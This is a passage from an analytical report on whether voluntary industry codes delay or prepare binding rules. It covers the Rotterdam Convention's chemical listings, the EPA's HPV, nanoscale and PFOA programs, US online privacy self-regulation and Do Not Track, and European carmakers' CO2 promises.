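3. A committee of experts reviews the notifications. If two of them, from different regions of the world, meet the treaty's criteria, the committee drafts a decision guidance document for importing countries and recommends the chemical for listing.
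4. The member countries decide by consensus whether to list it.
5. Each importing country then sends a response stating whether it will accept the chemical, and exporting countries must make sure that their companies comply.

The treaty kept the core of the voluntary procedure, in which countries share what they know about a chemical and each importing country decides whether to accept it. Hough describes the treaty as giving legal force to Article 9 of the FAO code. A joint FAO and UNEP group had supported the voluntary procedure, but the treaty created a formal review committee whose members are appointed by governments.

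The voluntary years also produced public institutions. Between 1998 and 2004, more than 170 countries named some 265 national authorities, so most countries already had an office in charge of the procedure when it became compulsory. But naming an office does not guarantee that it works well, and more than twenty years later several countries were still urging importers to send missing responses, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025).

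This success provides little evidence about codes written by companies, because UN agencies designed the procedure and governments did most of the work, leaving industry few chances to write its own obligations. The procedure was also less demanding for exporters than a ban would have been. The treaty took effect 15 years after the voluntary procedure began, although it is unclear whether governments would have agreed to a binding procedure sooner without that experience.

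### How a few countries block listings

The treaty's main weakness is that a single country can block a listing. The best-known example is chrysotile, or white asbestos, which some countries still use in roofing and pipes. Member countries agreed in 2006 that it met the criteria, but they have never listed it. Insurance Journal (2011) named Canada, Ukraine, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Vietnam among that year's objectors. By 2023 Canada was no longer among them. *UN Convention Defiled*, by the anti-asbestos campaigner Laurie Kazan-Allen, lists the 2023 opponents as Russia, Kazakhstan, Zimbabwe, India, Kyrgyzstan and Pakistan.

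Six of the treaty's 167 parties opposed the listing again at the 2025 conference in Geneva. The conference did list two pesticides, carbosulfan and a concentrated form of fenthion, both pending for about ten years. It postponed decisions on eight other substances, including mercury and the weedkiller paraquat, until the next conference. Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) gives the tentative dates as 19 to 30 April 2027, in Panama City.

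In 2023, supporters of listing tried to get around the veto by proposing a new annex for chemicals that had failed to win consensus. The procedure would have applied to these chemicals only in countries that ratified the annex. The proposal narrowly missed the three-fourths majority needed to change the treaty. The 2025 conference could agree only on smaller measures, such as more training for the expert committee, even though many delegates thought the committee was doing its job and the problem was the countries that blocked its recommendations.

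Producers fight hard over a listing, even though it bans nothing, because it now has consequences outside the treaty. The FAO's current pesticide code treats listed pesticides as highly hazardous, and a separate international framework aims to end the use of such pesticides in agriculture by 2035. Argentina and others also complain that private certification bodies treat a listing as a ban and refuse to certify their farmers' produce. Observers at the conference doubted this, because certifiers had classed many of the pesticides as hazardous before the treaty listed them.

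Whatever the size of the effect, the objectors believe a listing reduces their sales. The prospect of a compulsory standard had a similar effect on the European freight-container talks. The dispute over the pesticide chlorpyrifos shows how far objections to a listing can go. In May 2025 governments agreed to eliminate it, with exemptions, under the Stockholm Convention, a related treaty on long-lasting pollutants. Days later, at the same meeting in Geneva, they could not agree even to share information about it when it is traded, under the Rotterdam Convention.

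### Why the EPA asked for data it could rarely demand

The EPA turned to voluntary programs partly because its legal powers were weak. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, before requiring a company to test a chemical, it had to show that existing data were inadequate and that testing was necessary. It also had to show either that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or that companies made so much of it that substantial exposure or release was likely. The agency therefore needed some evidence about a chemical before it could require companies to produce more. Richard Denison (2007), in *High Hopes, Low Marks*, calculated that in 30 years the EPA had compelled tests on about 200 of the tens of thousands of chemicals on the market.

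Three voluntary programs had different aims. The High Production Volume (HPV) Challenge sought basic hazard data on chemicals that companies made or imported in amounts of at least a million pounds a year. In 1998 the EPA had found no public hazard data of this kind for 43 percent of them. The Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program sought information on engineered materials with particles or structures smaller than about 100 nanometres, which can behave differently from larger pieces of the same substance. The third program aimed to end the use of PFOA, one of the "forever chemicals" known as PFAS, which persists in the environment and in human blood and had harmed the development of laboratory animals.

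| | HPV Challenge | Nanoscale program | PFOA program |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Launch** | 1998 | January 2008 | January 2006 |
| **Target** | Complete basic data by the end of 2004 | No numerical target | Cut of 95 percent by 2010, then work toward elimination by 2015 |
| **Participation** | Sponsors for 88 percent of eligible chemicals | 29 companies and associations by December 2008 | All eight companies invited |
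| **Result** | Final data for 51 percent of sponsored chemicals by July 2007 | About 90 percent of materials likely to be on sale unreported | All eight state that they met the goals |
| **Binding rule** | Testing of 17 unsponsored chemicals, 2006 | One-time reporting, 2017 | Notice before new uses, proposed in 2015 |

### What the companies delivered

The HPV Challenge covered 2,164 chemicals after the EPA had removed some from its original list. Companies volunteered to sponsor 1,899 of them. A sponsor first summarized the existing data and published a plan for filling the gaps. The EPA and the public then had 120 days to comment, after which the sponsor was to run any tests and submit final data. Companies could also work through a parallel international program.

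Denison, a scientist at the campaign group Environmental Defense, welcomed the high participation and called the Challenge "incredibly successful" as a whole in the group's *10% Of High-Volume Chemicals Still Need Company Sponsors* (2004). But three years later, well after the deadline, nearly half the sponsored chemicals still lacked final data, and he gave the industry a D and the EPA a C-minus.

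Even so, companies had submitted what they considered final data on 959 chemicals in nine years, far more than the EPA had obtained by compulsion in 30. But this comparison makes the Challenge look more productive than it was, because most of its data came from existing studies and estimates rather than new tests. In their first submissions, companies proposed new testing for fewer than 10 percent of the data required. They used existing studies, many of them unpublished, for 50 to 60 percent, and estimated the rest from computer models or similar chemicals. The EPA and Environmental Defense reviewed these plans, and for 83 percent of them, one or both thought more testing was or might be necessary. Companies later revised many of the plans, but the EPA found gaps in at least two of the first five final submissions it assessed.

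The nanoscale program had much lower participation. The EPA approached more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations. Its *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009) states that the agency had received information on 123 materials by December 2008, but very few submissions included studies of toxicity or what happens to the material in the environment. Only four companies agreed to help develop new test data. The agency concluded that most companies were "not inclined to voluntarily test their nanoscale materials". A similar British program had received 11 submissions since 2006.

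Nobody had a complete list of the nanomaterials on sale, so the EPA estimated what was missing by comparing the submissions with two outside databases. It identified 91 chemicals that companies probably sold in nanoscale form, and the submissions covered 28 of them. The unreported share was higher for individual nanoscale materials, at about 90 percent, because a single chemical can come in many nanoscale forms. These figures are rough because one database did not separate research from commercial use and the other relied on manufacturers' advertising claims.

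The agency still called the program a success because it had learned about materials and safety practices sooner than it otherwise would have. The Environmental Defense Fund's *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data Needed to Determine Safety* (2009) judged the same results a failure. Both assessments had merit, because the program improved the agency's understanding of the market but did little to establish whether the materials were safe.

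In the PFOA program, the companies had to cut both their emissions and the PFOA in their products, usually measured against levels in 2000. Most stopped making and importing PFOA and similar chemicals and moved to substitutes, while some left the PFAS business altogether. But the evidence for these changes comes largely from the companies, which published percentage cuts and gave the supporting details to the EPA in confidence. The program also didn't cover their competitors, and the EPA's *Fact Sheet* on the program notes that companies outside it may still produce, import and use PFOA.

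Participation was high in the two programs where the EPA could identify the companies or chemicals it wanted covered. It could name the eight PFAS companies, and anyone could check its public list of high-volume chemicals for those without sponsors. Makers of nanomaterials could stay out without attracting attention. Cost may also have mattered, since HPV sponsors could rely heavily on existing data, but that cannot explain why eight companies agreed to give up PFOA. They may have expected regulation or lawsuits.

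### What binding rules followed

The HPV Challenge was planned in stages, with voluntary testing first and mandatory testing as a backstop. The EPA's *Data Collection and Development on High Production Volume (HPV) Chemicals* (2000) presented possible test rules as part of the same initiative, and the agency intended to compel testing of any "orphan" chemicals that no company would sponsor. In December 2000 it proposed tests for 37 of the 265 orphans, but it took more than five years to complete the rule, which by then covered only 17 chemicals. The agency later dropped one of those.

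The agency did improve the backstop. In 2006 it required manufacturers of unsponsored chemicals to submit unpublished safety studies and production data, hoping to gather the evidence it needed for further test rules. It issued two more in 2011. The second, *Testing of Certain High Production Volume Chemicals; Third Group of Chemicals* (EPA, 2011), covered 15 chemicals. For the last 45 unsponsored chemicals, the agency proposed tests for the 23 with exposure it could document and a different kind of rule for the other 22. Denison and Tracy (2012) praised this combination as innovative and efficient. By then, seven years had passed since the Challenge's original deadline.

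The nanoscale rule also came late. In January 2009, a year before the voluntary program was due to end, the EPA wrote that it would consider compulsory reporting and testing. It did not propose a reporting rule until 2015 or complete it until January 2017. This delay is hard to blame on the voluntary program, since most of it came afterwards. Arnold & Porter's *EPA Issues Final Rule Requiring Reporting on Nanoscale Substances* (2017), a law firm's summary, mentions years of development, heavy public comment and scrutiny by the White House budget office.

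The rule reflects some of the program's experience. In 2008 the agency often could not tell which material a company had reported. The EPA's *Chemical Substances When Manufactured or Processed as Nanoscale Materials* (2017) sets out when two forms of a chemical count as separate, based on their size and properties, shape or coating. Companies did not have to repeat information they had already given voluntarily. But the rule requires them to report only what they know or can reasonably find out, and it exempts those with annual sales below $11 million. It requires no new tests, although the lack of test data was the most serious gap the program revealed.

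The EPA proposed a "significant new use rule" for PFOA in January 2015, the program's final year, according to its *Per- and Polyfluoroalkyl Substances (PFASs) under TSCA*. The agency had proposed the same kind of rule for some of the orphan chemicals. Such a rule requires companies to notify the EPA before they start a new use, so that the agency can object. It would therefore make it harder for anyone to return to a business that the eight companies had left. According to a timeline by EWG, an environmental campaign group, the rule had still not taken effect in February 2020. The agency completed it later that year.

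We would expect this pattern if voluntary action increases support for a law that copies it. The eight companies had already paid to change their products, so they had little to lose from a rule that restrained competitors. The rule also benefited the public, because a company can reverse a voluntary phase-out. But for about five years after the program ended, the new-use rule did not stop other companies from taking up the same business.

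### Did the programs inform or delay the 2016 reform?

In June 2016 Congress rewrote the Toxic Substances Control Act through the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act. The EPA can now order tests without first showing that a chemical may be dangerous. It must rank chemicals already on the market and evaluate the risks of the high-priority ones by set deadlines. It must also decide whether a new chemical is safe before a company can start making it. In return, the law generally prevents states from adopting new restrictions once the EPA has regulated a chemical or found that it poses no unreasonable risk.

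The voluntary programs may have helped show Congress what was wrong with the old law. The National Academy of Sciences had already documented the data gap in 1984, but the HPV Challenge showed how little the agency could do when companies refused to cooperate. The power to order tests addresses that weakness directly. The nanoscale program added evidence that few companies would test a new kind of material unless they had to.

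The Challenge may also have prepared the agency for its new duties. By December 2006 the EPA had run 755 of the chemicals through an automated system to sort them by priority. It could not place 36 percent of them because the data were incomplete or ambiguous, but the agency was gaining practice at the kind of ranking the 2016 law would require. It had also started to publish its own hazard assessments instead of relying on the manufacturers'.

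The programs may instead have made reform seem less urgent. The new law came eighteen years after the Challenge was launched. According to Denison, the American Chemistry Council was claiming in 2007 that the Challenge was finished and the data gap closed, while hundreds of final submissions were still missing. He objected that the program gathered only screening data, which were too limited to fully assess even the chemicals it covered, and that it did not cover tens of thousands of others.

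The EPA had hoped that the industry would make such testing routine, but the Challenge did not achieve this either. By 2007, companies had sponsored only 40 percent of the 574 chemicals that had newly reached high volumes, and none of the resulting data were public.

Denison's evidence shows that the industry used the Challenge to argue that the problem was solved, but not that legislators believed this or postponed a bill because of it. Comparison with Europe makes the charge of delay less convincing. In 2006 the European Union adopted REACH, a law that makes companies register safety data before they can sell most chemicals in quantity. The chemical industry's voluntary testing was international, and it did not prevent that law. American politics may have made a code more useful for delaying legislation, but the long wait in the United States could also have had other causes, such as the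 difficulty of passing any major environmental law.

The case that the programs informed the reform is therefore somewhat stronger, at least as an account of what officials had learned by 2016. It is still partly inferred from how closely the new powers match the earlier failures. This account does not explain the limits on state rules. Those limits are one sign of entrenchment, but none of the three programs dealt with state law, and companies had their own reasons to want a single national standard.

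### The reformed law in 2026

Ten years after the reform, the law is in force, but the Senate has been considering an overhaul. More than 30 scientists, health professionals and public health advocates urged senators not to weaken the law, according to *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk* (SEJ, 2026). The law allows the EPA to charge companies fees toward the cost of its reviews. Congress extended that authority in a temporary spending law that President Trump signed on September 2, according to *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (Bergeson, 2026).

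The EPA is also still short of data on PFAS, two decades after it recruited the eight companies. In October 2023 it issued a rule requiring manufacturers to report on these chemicals, but it has repeatedly put off the deadline. On August 5, 2026, the Senate rejected a Democratic attempt to prevent another delay. Susan Collins of Maine was the only Republican to support the attempt (Borst, 2026, *Senate blocks move to scrap new PFAS reporting deadline*). Democrats then won both houses of Congress in the November elections, a result that *The "Blue Tsunami" Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters* (Aidala, 2026) called a sea change. The new majorities take office in January 2027, and a bill to loosen the act will probably be harder to pass after that.

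## Why did online privacy in the United States stay voluntary for so long?

In May 2000 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked Congress for a law to protect people's privacy on commercial websites. It had spent several years encouraging companies to do this voluntarily and had concluded they were not doing enough. In October 2001, under a new chairman, it decided that a law would be premature. A law already protected the privacy of children under 13. The FTC had asked for it in 1998, and Congress had passed it within four months.

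### What the website surveys measured

The FTC judged websites by four principles that governments in North America and Europe had been developing since 1973. Notice means telling people what information a site collects and how it uses it. Choice means letting people refuse uses of their information beyond the purpose they gave it for. Access means letting them see and correct their data, and security means protecting the data from unauthorized use.

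In 1998, Federal Trade Commission (FTC) staff examined more than 1,400 websites. Only 14 percent of a sample of 674 commercial sites disclosed anything about how they handled personal information, according to the FTC's announcement of the results. Billy Tauzin, who chaired a House subcommittee on consumer protection, told companies to write guidelines or "run the risk that Congress will do it for you", the Minnesota Daily's *Internet privacy rights* reported. The same month, a coalition of companies and trade associations called the Online Privacy Alliance published guidelines, and the FTC agreed to give the industry more time.

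Mary Culnan, a Georgetown University professor, ran two industry-funded surveys the next year. *Self-Regulation and Privacy Online* (Landesberg and Mazzarella, 1999), the FTC's second report to Congress on the subject, described real progress on notice but little on the other principles. The commissioners voted 3–1 to issue the report, which advised against legislation for the time being. For the third report, *Privacy Online* (FTC, 2000), staff examined a random sample of 335 busy sites and 91 of the 100 busiest.

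| | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad sample: any privacy disclosure | 14% | 66% | 88% |
| Broad sample: all four principles | Not reported | 10% | 20% |
| Busiest sites: any privacy disclosure | 71% | 93% | 100% |
| Busiest sites: all four principles | Not reported | 22% | 42% |

The first row makes the improvement between 1998 and 1999 look larger than it was. The FTC drew its 1998 sample from a list of more than 225,000 sites, but Culnan drew hers from the 7,500 busiest servers, whose owners were more likely to have a privacy policy. The figures for the busiest sites are a fairer comparison.

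The scoring in 2000 was generous in some ways. A site could get credit for access just by letting customers update an email address. Requiring sites to let people both see their data and correct or delete it would have cut the share of the broad sample meeting all four principles from 20 to 11 percent. A looser definition of choice, however, would have raised that share from 20 to 27 percent. The staff also recorded what sites promised without checking whether they kept those promises.

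Even so, the FTC had built some capacity during these two years. It had agreed principles, its own measurement method and records from before most companies had acted. Most sites fell well short of the principles under every scoring method it used.

### The vote for a law and the reversal

The commissioners voted 3–2 to recommend a law that would have made the four principles compulsory for consumer websites and let an agency write the detailed rules. Orson Swindle voted against it and complained in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Orson Swindle* that the majority had not weighed the costs of a law and had understated the industry's progress. The broad sample had risen from 10 to 25 percent in a year when scored by a method closer to Culnan's. Swindle also objected that the majority wanted a law because voluntary action could not ensure that every site would follow the leaders. He was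 right that no voluntary program could pass that test, but the companies that refuse to join are also one of the main reasons for having a law.

Thomas Leary, who dissented in part, thought clear notice would usually be enough. In a statement on *The Federal Trade Commission's May 2000 Report To Congress on Online Privacy* (2000), he added that any law should cover offline businesses too.

Two months later the agency made a similar recommendation about companies that track people from site to site to choose ads for them. The leading companies had formed the Network Advertising Initiative (NAI) and negotiated a code with officials. The FTC's *Online Profiling* (2000) praised the code and reported that NAI members accounted for more than 90 percent of the industry by revenue and ads served. It still asked for "backstop legislation" to cover companies outside the NAI, including new ones and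 any members that later left. Under the proposed law, the NAI's code could have qualified as a safe harbor, meaning companies that followed it would count as obeying the law.

Congress had passed neither proposal when Timothy Muris became FTC chairman in June 2001. In a speech that October, he conceded there were good arguments for privacy legislation but said it was "too soon" to conclude that anyone could write a workable law (FTC, 2001). He promised to increase the agency's privacy resources by 50 percent, create a national do-not-call list and enforce existing laws, including against companies that broke their own privacy promises.

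Washington Technology's *Infotech and the Law* (2001) lists three objections that Muris raised to a new law: privacy notices were a wasteful way to protect people, offline data collection could be just as harmful, and the internet economy was too weak to bear new costs. The first objection drew on experience with a 1999 law that required banks and other financial companies to send their customers privacy notices. It produced "a blizzard of barely comprehensible privacy notices," in words quoted by Chief Marketer's *FTC Chairman Calls for Moderate Privacy Agenda* (2001). A law that mainly required websites to post notices might have done little good either.

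The voluntary codes help to explain why the FTC waited until 2000 to ask for a law, because the agency cited the industry's efforts as its reason for waiting in both 1998 and 1999. They explain less well what happened in 2001. Muris did not argue that the codes had solved the problem, and the agency had asked for a law in the same report that praised the NAI. The change of leadership and the slowing economy probably mattered more.

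### Why children got a law

The 1998 survey also covered sites aimed at children, 89 percent of which collected personal information from children. Only 1 percent required a parent's consent first. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which President Clinton signed that October, made sites obtain verifiable consent from a parent before collecting data from a child under 13, with some exceptions. Parents could also see what a site held about their child and stop it from collecting more.

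The law gave industry codes a role through co-regulation. A trade group or other organization could submit its guidelines to the FTC, and companies in an approved program would answer mainly to that program instead of facing a formal investigation.

Congress probably acted quickly because few people would defend collecting a child's details without a parent's knowledge. For a similar reason, the clothing codes in Gordon's study covered child labour more often than freedom of association. The FTC also asked for a children's law immediately, but gave companies two more years to improve their treatment of adults.

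Swindle cited press reports that the law had led some small companies to stop serving children, and one lawyer's estimate that compliance would cost clients $60,000 to $100,000 a year. FTC approval did not guarantee that a program would supervise its members properly. In 2021 the agency removed a program from its approved list for the first time, after raising concerns about the program's monitoring.

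The FTC finished a major revision of the children's rule in January 2025 and gave companies until April 2026 to comply with most of it. Sites now generally need separate consent from a parent before they disclose a child's data to outside companies, such as advertisers, and they cannot keep the data indefinitely. Approved programs must publish lists of their members and report more to the FTC. Because the codes operate under a statute, the agency could tighten its supervision of them without the industry's agreement.

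### The opt-out cookie

No statute supported the NAI's code for adults. The companies had drafted it in talks with the FTC and the Commerce Department, and consumer groups had little influence over it. *The Network Advertising Initiative* (Dixon, 2007), a report for the privacy campaign group World Privacy Forum, says that officials invited some of these groups to see a version only eight days before the FTC published the final text, after seven senators had complained.

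Network advertisers recognise a person on different websites with a cookie, a small file stored by the person's browser. Under the code, each member offered a second cookie that made its servers stop targeting ads at that person. To opt out, people had to find the NAI's website, tick a box for each company and accept its opt-out cookie. The code was stricter about identity, requiring companies to get permission before linking someone's name to browsing records they had already collected anonymously.

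This method was weak because people who cared about privacy often deleted their cookies, including the ones that recorded their refusal, and some security programs deleted them automatically. The World Privacy Forum's *The National Advertising Initiative*, an online edition of Dixon's report, also describes tests in which the NAI's page failed to set some of the cookies. On some standard combinations of computer and browser, the failure rate was above 50 percent. Results varied so much with people's settings that the Forum could not give an overall rate.

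Trevor Hughes, the NAI's executive director, replied that its tool was designed for one kind of advertising and was not "a one-size fits-all solution", according to ClickZ's *States Could Target Behavioral Sector as Industry Battles for Self-Regulation*. But by 2007 companies had other ways to track people, and the code had not changed since 2000.

Membership had also collapsed. The World Privacy Forum counted 12 members in November 2000, five a year later, and two in 2002 and 2003. From 2002, companies could become associate members, which did not have to follow the code, and in 2005 and 2006 associates outnumbered full members.

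Dixon attributes the collapse to the fading threat of legislation. The timing fits, but several founding companies closed or merged when the internet boom ended. The numbers are also not directly comparable with the FTC's earlier figure of 90 percent, which measured members' share of revenue and ads, so two large companies could still have accounted for much of the market.

Later events further support Dixon's explanation. The FTC returned to the subject in 2007 and proposed new principles for the industry. The NAI began reviewing its code, and Google applied to join, according to ClickZ's *Behavioral Targeting Firms to Reassess Self-Regulation Rules*. An NAI representative later said that the group had about 95 members and checked their compliance every year, according to AdExchanger's *Think Do Not Track Is Defined? Think Again*. Interest in the code revived when regulators started paying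 attention again, as the forestalling model would predict.

### Were sites with privacy seals safer?

Privacy seals were supposed to provide the enforcement that these codes lacked. A website paid a certifier such as TRUSTe, which checked the site's privacy practices and let it display a logo. In 2000, only 8 percent of websites in the FTC's broad sample had a seal, compared with 45 percent of the busiest sites.

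In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) tested whether sites with seals deserved more trust. He used ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company that automatically visited websites, entered a new email address in each form and counted the messages that followed. It also used a virtual computer to install the programs each site offered and check for spyware.

Among roughly half a million popular sites, SiteAdvisor rated 5.4 percent of those with a TRUSTe seal as untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 percent of those without one. The gap remained when Edelman compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which had more ways to fail. The share of TRUSTe members that later failed SiteAdvisor's tests also grew as membership expanded, from none of the 28 members in January 1998 to 3.4 percent of 1,554 in January 2006.

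Edelman's explanation is adverse selection, in which the firms with the most to hide are the most eager for a certificate. An honest company with a good reputation gains little from a seal, but a dubious one can use it to reassure visitors. The certifier also loses a fee whenever it turns an applicant away. Edelman cites one count that TRUSTe had revoked only two certificates in ten years. TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change its practices.

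TRUSTe (2006) disputed an earlier version of Edelman's study, saying that 12 percent of applicants failed to earn a seal and that every successful applicant had to change something first. TRUSTe's rules did not forbid everything SiteAdvisor tested for, so a site could send large volumes of email without breaking them. Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, thought its tests were closer to what visitors cared about. His results are therefore better evidence that seals misled the public than that certified sites broke TRUSTe's rules.

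In 2014 the FTC charged that TRUSTe had failed more than 1,000 times to carry out the annual reviews it had promised. TRUSTe had also been responsible for enforcing the NAI's code, and it had joined the NAI as an associate member in 2005.

A rival seal from the Better Business Bureau did better in Edelman's data. Only 3 of its 287 sites were rated untrustworthy, although the sample was too small to show a clear advantage. The Bureau checked sites more thoroughly, but applications were slow and few sites took part. It eventually stopped accepting new applicants.

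Later work was less conclusive. Listokin (2015), in *Industry Self-Regulation of Consumer Data Privacy and Security*, studied about 10,000 popular sites and found that belonging to an advertising trade association made no difference to privacy and security. Some evidence suggested that a TRUSTe seal made both worse, but this depended on how Listokin measured privacy, and researchers still had no agreed way to measure how well a website protected its visitors fifteen years after the FTC's surveys.

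### Do Not Track

In 2007, campaigners proposed a simpler way to refuse tracking, modelled on the national do-not-call list. By 2011 the idea had become a browser setting called Do Not Track. When someone switched it on, the browser added a short line to every request, stating that the person did not want to be tracked. This solved the main technical problems of the NAI's system, because people no longer had to find each advertiser or keep a special cookie.

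But the browser could only make the request, and each website or advertiser decided whether to honour it. The FTC's staff endorsed the idea in 2010, and in February 2012 the advertising industry promised to respect a browser signal by the end of the year. The World Wide Web Consortium, which develops technical standards for the web, was trying to agree on what companies would have to do to respect it. Privacy advocates wanted companies to stop collecting most data about the person, while advertisers wanted to keep collecting some of it and stop only certain uses, such as targeted ads.

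Microsoft then turned the setting on by default in Internet Explorer 10. Advertisers argued that a default did not express anyone's choice, and their main alliance told members they did not have to honour it. The alliance left the standards talks in 2013. A few companies, including Pinterest, honoured the signal, but most ignored it, and the consortium closed its working group in January 2019 without finishing a standard. Mozilla removed the setting from Firefox in 2025.

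The argument about defaults had some merit, because a signal that every browser sends automatically is weak evidence of what a particular person wants. But the argument also protected the industry's revenue. Few people had ever used the opt-out cookies, so offering them cost the industry little. A reliable signal from a popular browser could have removed a large part of the audience for targeted ads, and the companies had no legal duty to accept that loss.

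### Negotiating codes with and without a statute

The Obama administration tried to break the deadlock in 2012 with a plan for privacy legislation and negotiated codes. Congress would set broad requirements, and companies, campaigners and other groups would work out the details together. Congress did not pass the law, but the Commerce Department went ahead with the negotiations.

The first talks, on privacy notices for mobile apps, produced a draft code in 2013. The second, on facial recognition, began in February 2014. In June 2015 nine consumer and privacy groups walked out after no company or trade association in the talks would agree with them that a business should get permission before using the technology to identify a stranger on the street. A year later the remaining participants published guidelines that did not require consent.

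Segerson and Miceli's bargaining model helps explain this failure. The companies faced no serious prospect of a federal law, so they had little reason to accept a consent rule. The campaigners could get stronger protections through state law, because Illinois and Texas already required companies to get consent before collecting face scans for commercial use. By staying, they would have lent their support to a code weaker than those laws.

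The Netherlands had been negotiating privacy codes since 1989, but under a statute. For *Dutch Treat*, Hirsch (2012) interviewed regulators, industry representatives and privacy advocates involved in the program. Dutch law set general requirements for handling personal data. An industry could draft a code explaining what those requirements meant for its business and submit it to the regulator. Companies that followed an approved code counted as complying with the law. The regulator had approved more than eighteen codes by 2012, for industries such as banking, insurance, direct marketing and pharmaceuticals.

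In the Netherlands, the general law applied even if negotiations failed, so companies were negotiating only over what their obligations meant, and an approved code gave them more certainty. In the American talks, companies could walk away without any new obligation and had less to gain from an agreement.

Codes backed by a statute still had weaknesses, and to remedy them Hirsch recommended that an American version include outside audits, a role for other interested groups, protection for new companies and easier ways to update the codes. The number of approved codes is also a poor measure of whether companies obeyed them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which replaced the Dutch system in 2018, still allows industry codes, but following one is only evidence of compliance. An accredited body must monitor the private companies that sign up.

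### What the voluntary years left behind

The American codes were most useful in giving the FTC promises to enforce. The agency had no general power to make websites protect privacy, but it could act against deception, and a company that published a privacy policy and then ignored it was deceiving people. The FTC used this argument in its first internet privacy case, in 1998, when it charged GeoCities, a popular host of personal web pages, with misrepresenting why it was collecting people's details.

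A promise to follow an industry code could have the same effect. In 2012 Google agreed to pay $22.5 million over charges that it had misled users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking cookies. One charge was that it had falsely claimed to follow the NAI's code, which required members to disclose their practices. Most of these cases were settled, so they set no binding precedent. But the legal scholars Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog have compared them to common law, because companies and their lawyers study them to learn what the FTC will tolerate.

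This approach barely constrained companies that promised little. California partly closed that gap with a 2003 law that required commercial websites to post a privacy policy and follow it, but companies could still write vague policies that permitted almost anything.

The idea behind Do Not Track also survived. In 2020 a group of researchers, publishers and technology companies introduced the Global Privacy Control, which works almost the same way. By then, California had given people a legal right to stop businesses from selling their data, and its regulations required businesses to treat such a signal as a valid request. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle charges that included ignoring the signal.

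Chrome and some other popular browsers did not include the setting, so many people had to install an extension to use it. In October 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a law that requires browsers to include an opt-out setting from January 2027. The year before, he had vetoed a broader version that also covered mobile operating systems.

The voluntary phase contributed a tested technical design and years of argument about what a signal should mean, but it may also have weakened the law. Like the NAI's code, California's law generally lets companies sell an adult's data until the person objects. It is hard to know how much of this came from the industry, since the FTC's own principle of choice also allowed an opt-out.

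As 2026 began, Congress still had not passed the general privacy law that the FTC had requested in 2000. It came closest in 2022, when a House committee approved a bill by 53 votes to 2, but the full House never voted on it. A successor failed in 2024. By then the main disputes were over whether individuals could sue and whether a federal law should override state ones. About twenty states had passed general privacy laws by the start of 2026, and companies that had once opposed federal legislation increasingly wanted a single national standard. Democrats have usually been less willing than Republicans to override the stronger state laws. As one possible compromise, the 2022 bill would have replaced most state privacy laws but required the FTC to create a national way for people to opt out.

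## What happened where binding rules were prepared or threatened from the start?

For most of their history, the American privacy codes faced no serious prospect of a law. A defender of voluntary codes could therefore blame the lack of a legal threat and argue that companies behave differently when officials have a binding rule ready. Four other regimes offer a test of that argument. European car makers and British device makers faced an early threat of legislation. The EU designed its disinformation code to fit inside a law, and American nuclear operators created their own inspectorate when a public regulator already controlled their licences.

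### The car makers' promise

In 1998 the European car makers' association, ACEA, promised that its members' new cars would emit an average of 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2008. According to DieselNet's *EU*, a reference page on emission rules, this was a 25 percent cut from the 1995 level of 186 grams. Japanese and Korean manufacturers promised to reach the same level by 2009. IEMA's *Carmakers under pressure to speed up CO2 cuts* (2005) explains that the companies hoped to avoid a threatened EU law. The agreement left open the possibility of a further cut to 120 grams by 2012.

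The promise was much more precise than Responsible Care's call for "ongoing reduction". It had a numerical target, a deadline and an official laboratory test, and the European Commission reported the results every year. But the target applied to all ACEA members' cars combined. No company had its own target, so each could hope that the others would make the expensive cuts.

ACEA's members beat their interim 2003 target of 165 to 170 grams, but their progress then slowed sharply. It picked up again after February 2007, when the Commission announced that it would propose a law. The table uses figures from the European Commission's *Progress report on implementation of the Community’s integrated approach* (2010).

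| Period | ACEA average, grams per km | Average fall per year | Prospect of a law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–03 | 169.2 to 162.5 | 2.2 | General threat |
| 2003–06 | 162.5 to 159.7 | 0.9 | General threat |
| 2006–09 | 159.7 to 145.1 | 4.9 | Announced in 2007, passed in 2009 |

In 2008 the ACEA average was 152.3 grams, so the companies had delivered about three-quarters of the promised cut. The Japanese and Korean makers came closer, at 142.6 and 141.8 grams in 2009.

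The companies had known about the threat since 1998, but a specific proposal seems to have had more effect. *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009), a report by the campaign group Transport & Environment, describes how manufacturers introduced fuel-saving models in 2008 in response to the coming regulation. It also credits record oil prices and new car taxes based on emissions. The recession then changed what people bought, and several governments paid drivers to scrap old cars, but both influences came mostly after the middle of 2008. Emissions had already been falling faster before then, by 3.7 grams a year between 2006 and 2008.

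Transport & Environment believes the broken promise inspired the law, since it was clear by 2006 that the industry would miss its target. The recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009) give a slightly different reason: despite progress toward 140 grams, the EU would not reach its own goal of 120 grams by 2012 without further measures.

### How the car law used weight

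The 2009 regulation gave each manufacturer its own target. It aimed for an average of 130 grams across all new cars, but allowed heavier cars to emit more:

Limit = 130 + 0.0457 × (M − 1,372)

Here M is the car's mass in kilograms, and 1,372 kilograms was roughly the average for a new car. A car of that weight had a limit of 130 grams, while the limit was about 116 grams for a car weighing 1,072 kilograms and about 148 for one weighing 1,772. Each manufacturer had to keep the average emissions of all the cars it sold in a year at or below the average of their limits, so individual models could exceed their own limits. If the average emissions were too high, the manufacturer paid a penalty for each excess gram, multiplied by the number of cars.

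This formula divided the burden between makers of small and large cars, which the collective promise had left to the industry to settle. But it weakened the incentive to build lighter cars. A company that removed 100 kilograms from every car would save fuel but face a target 4.6 grams stricter.

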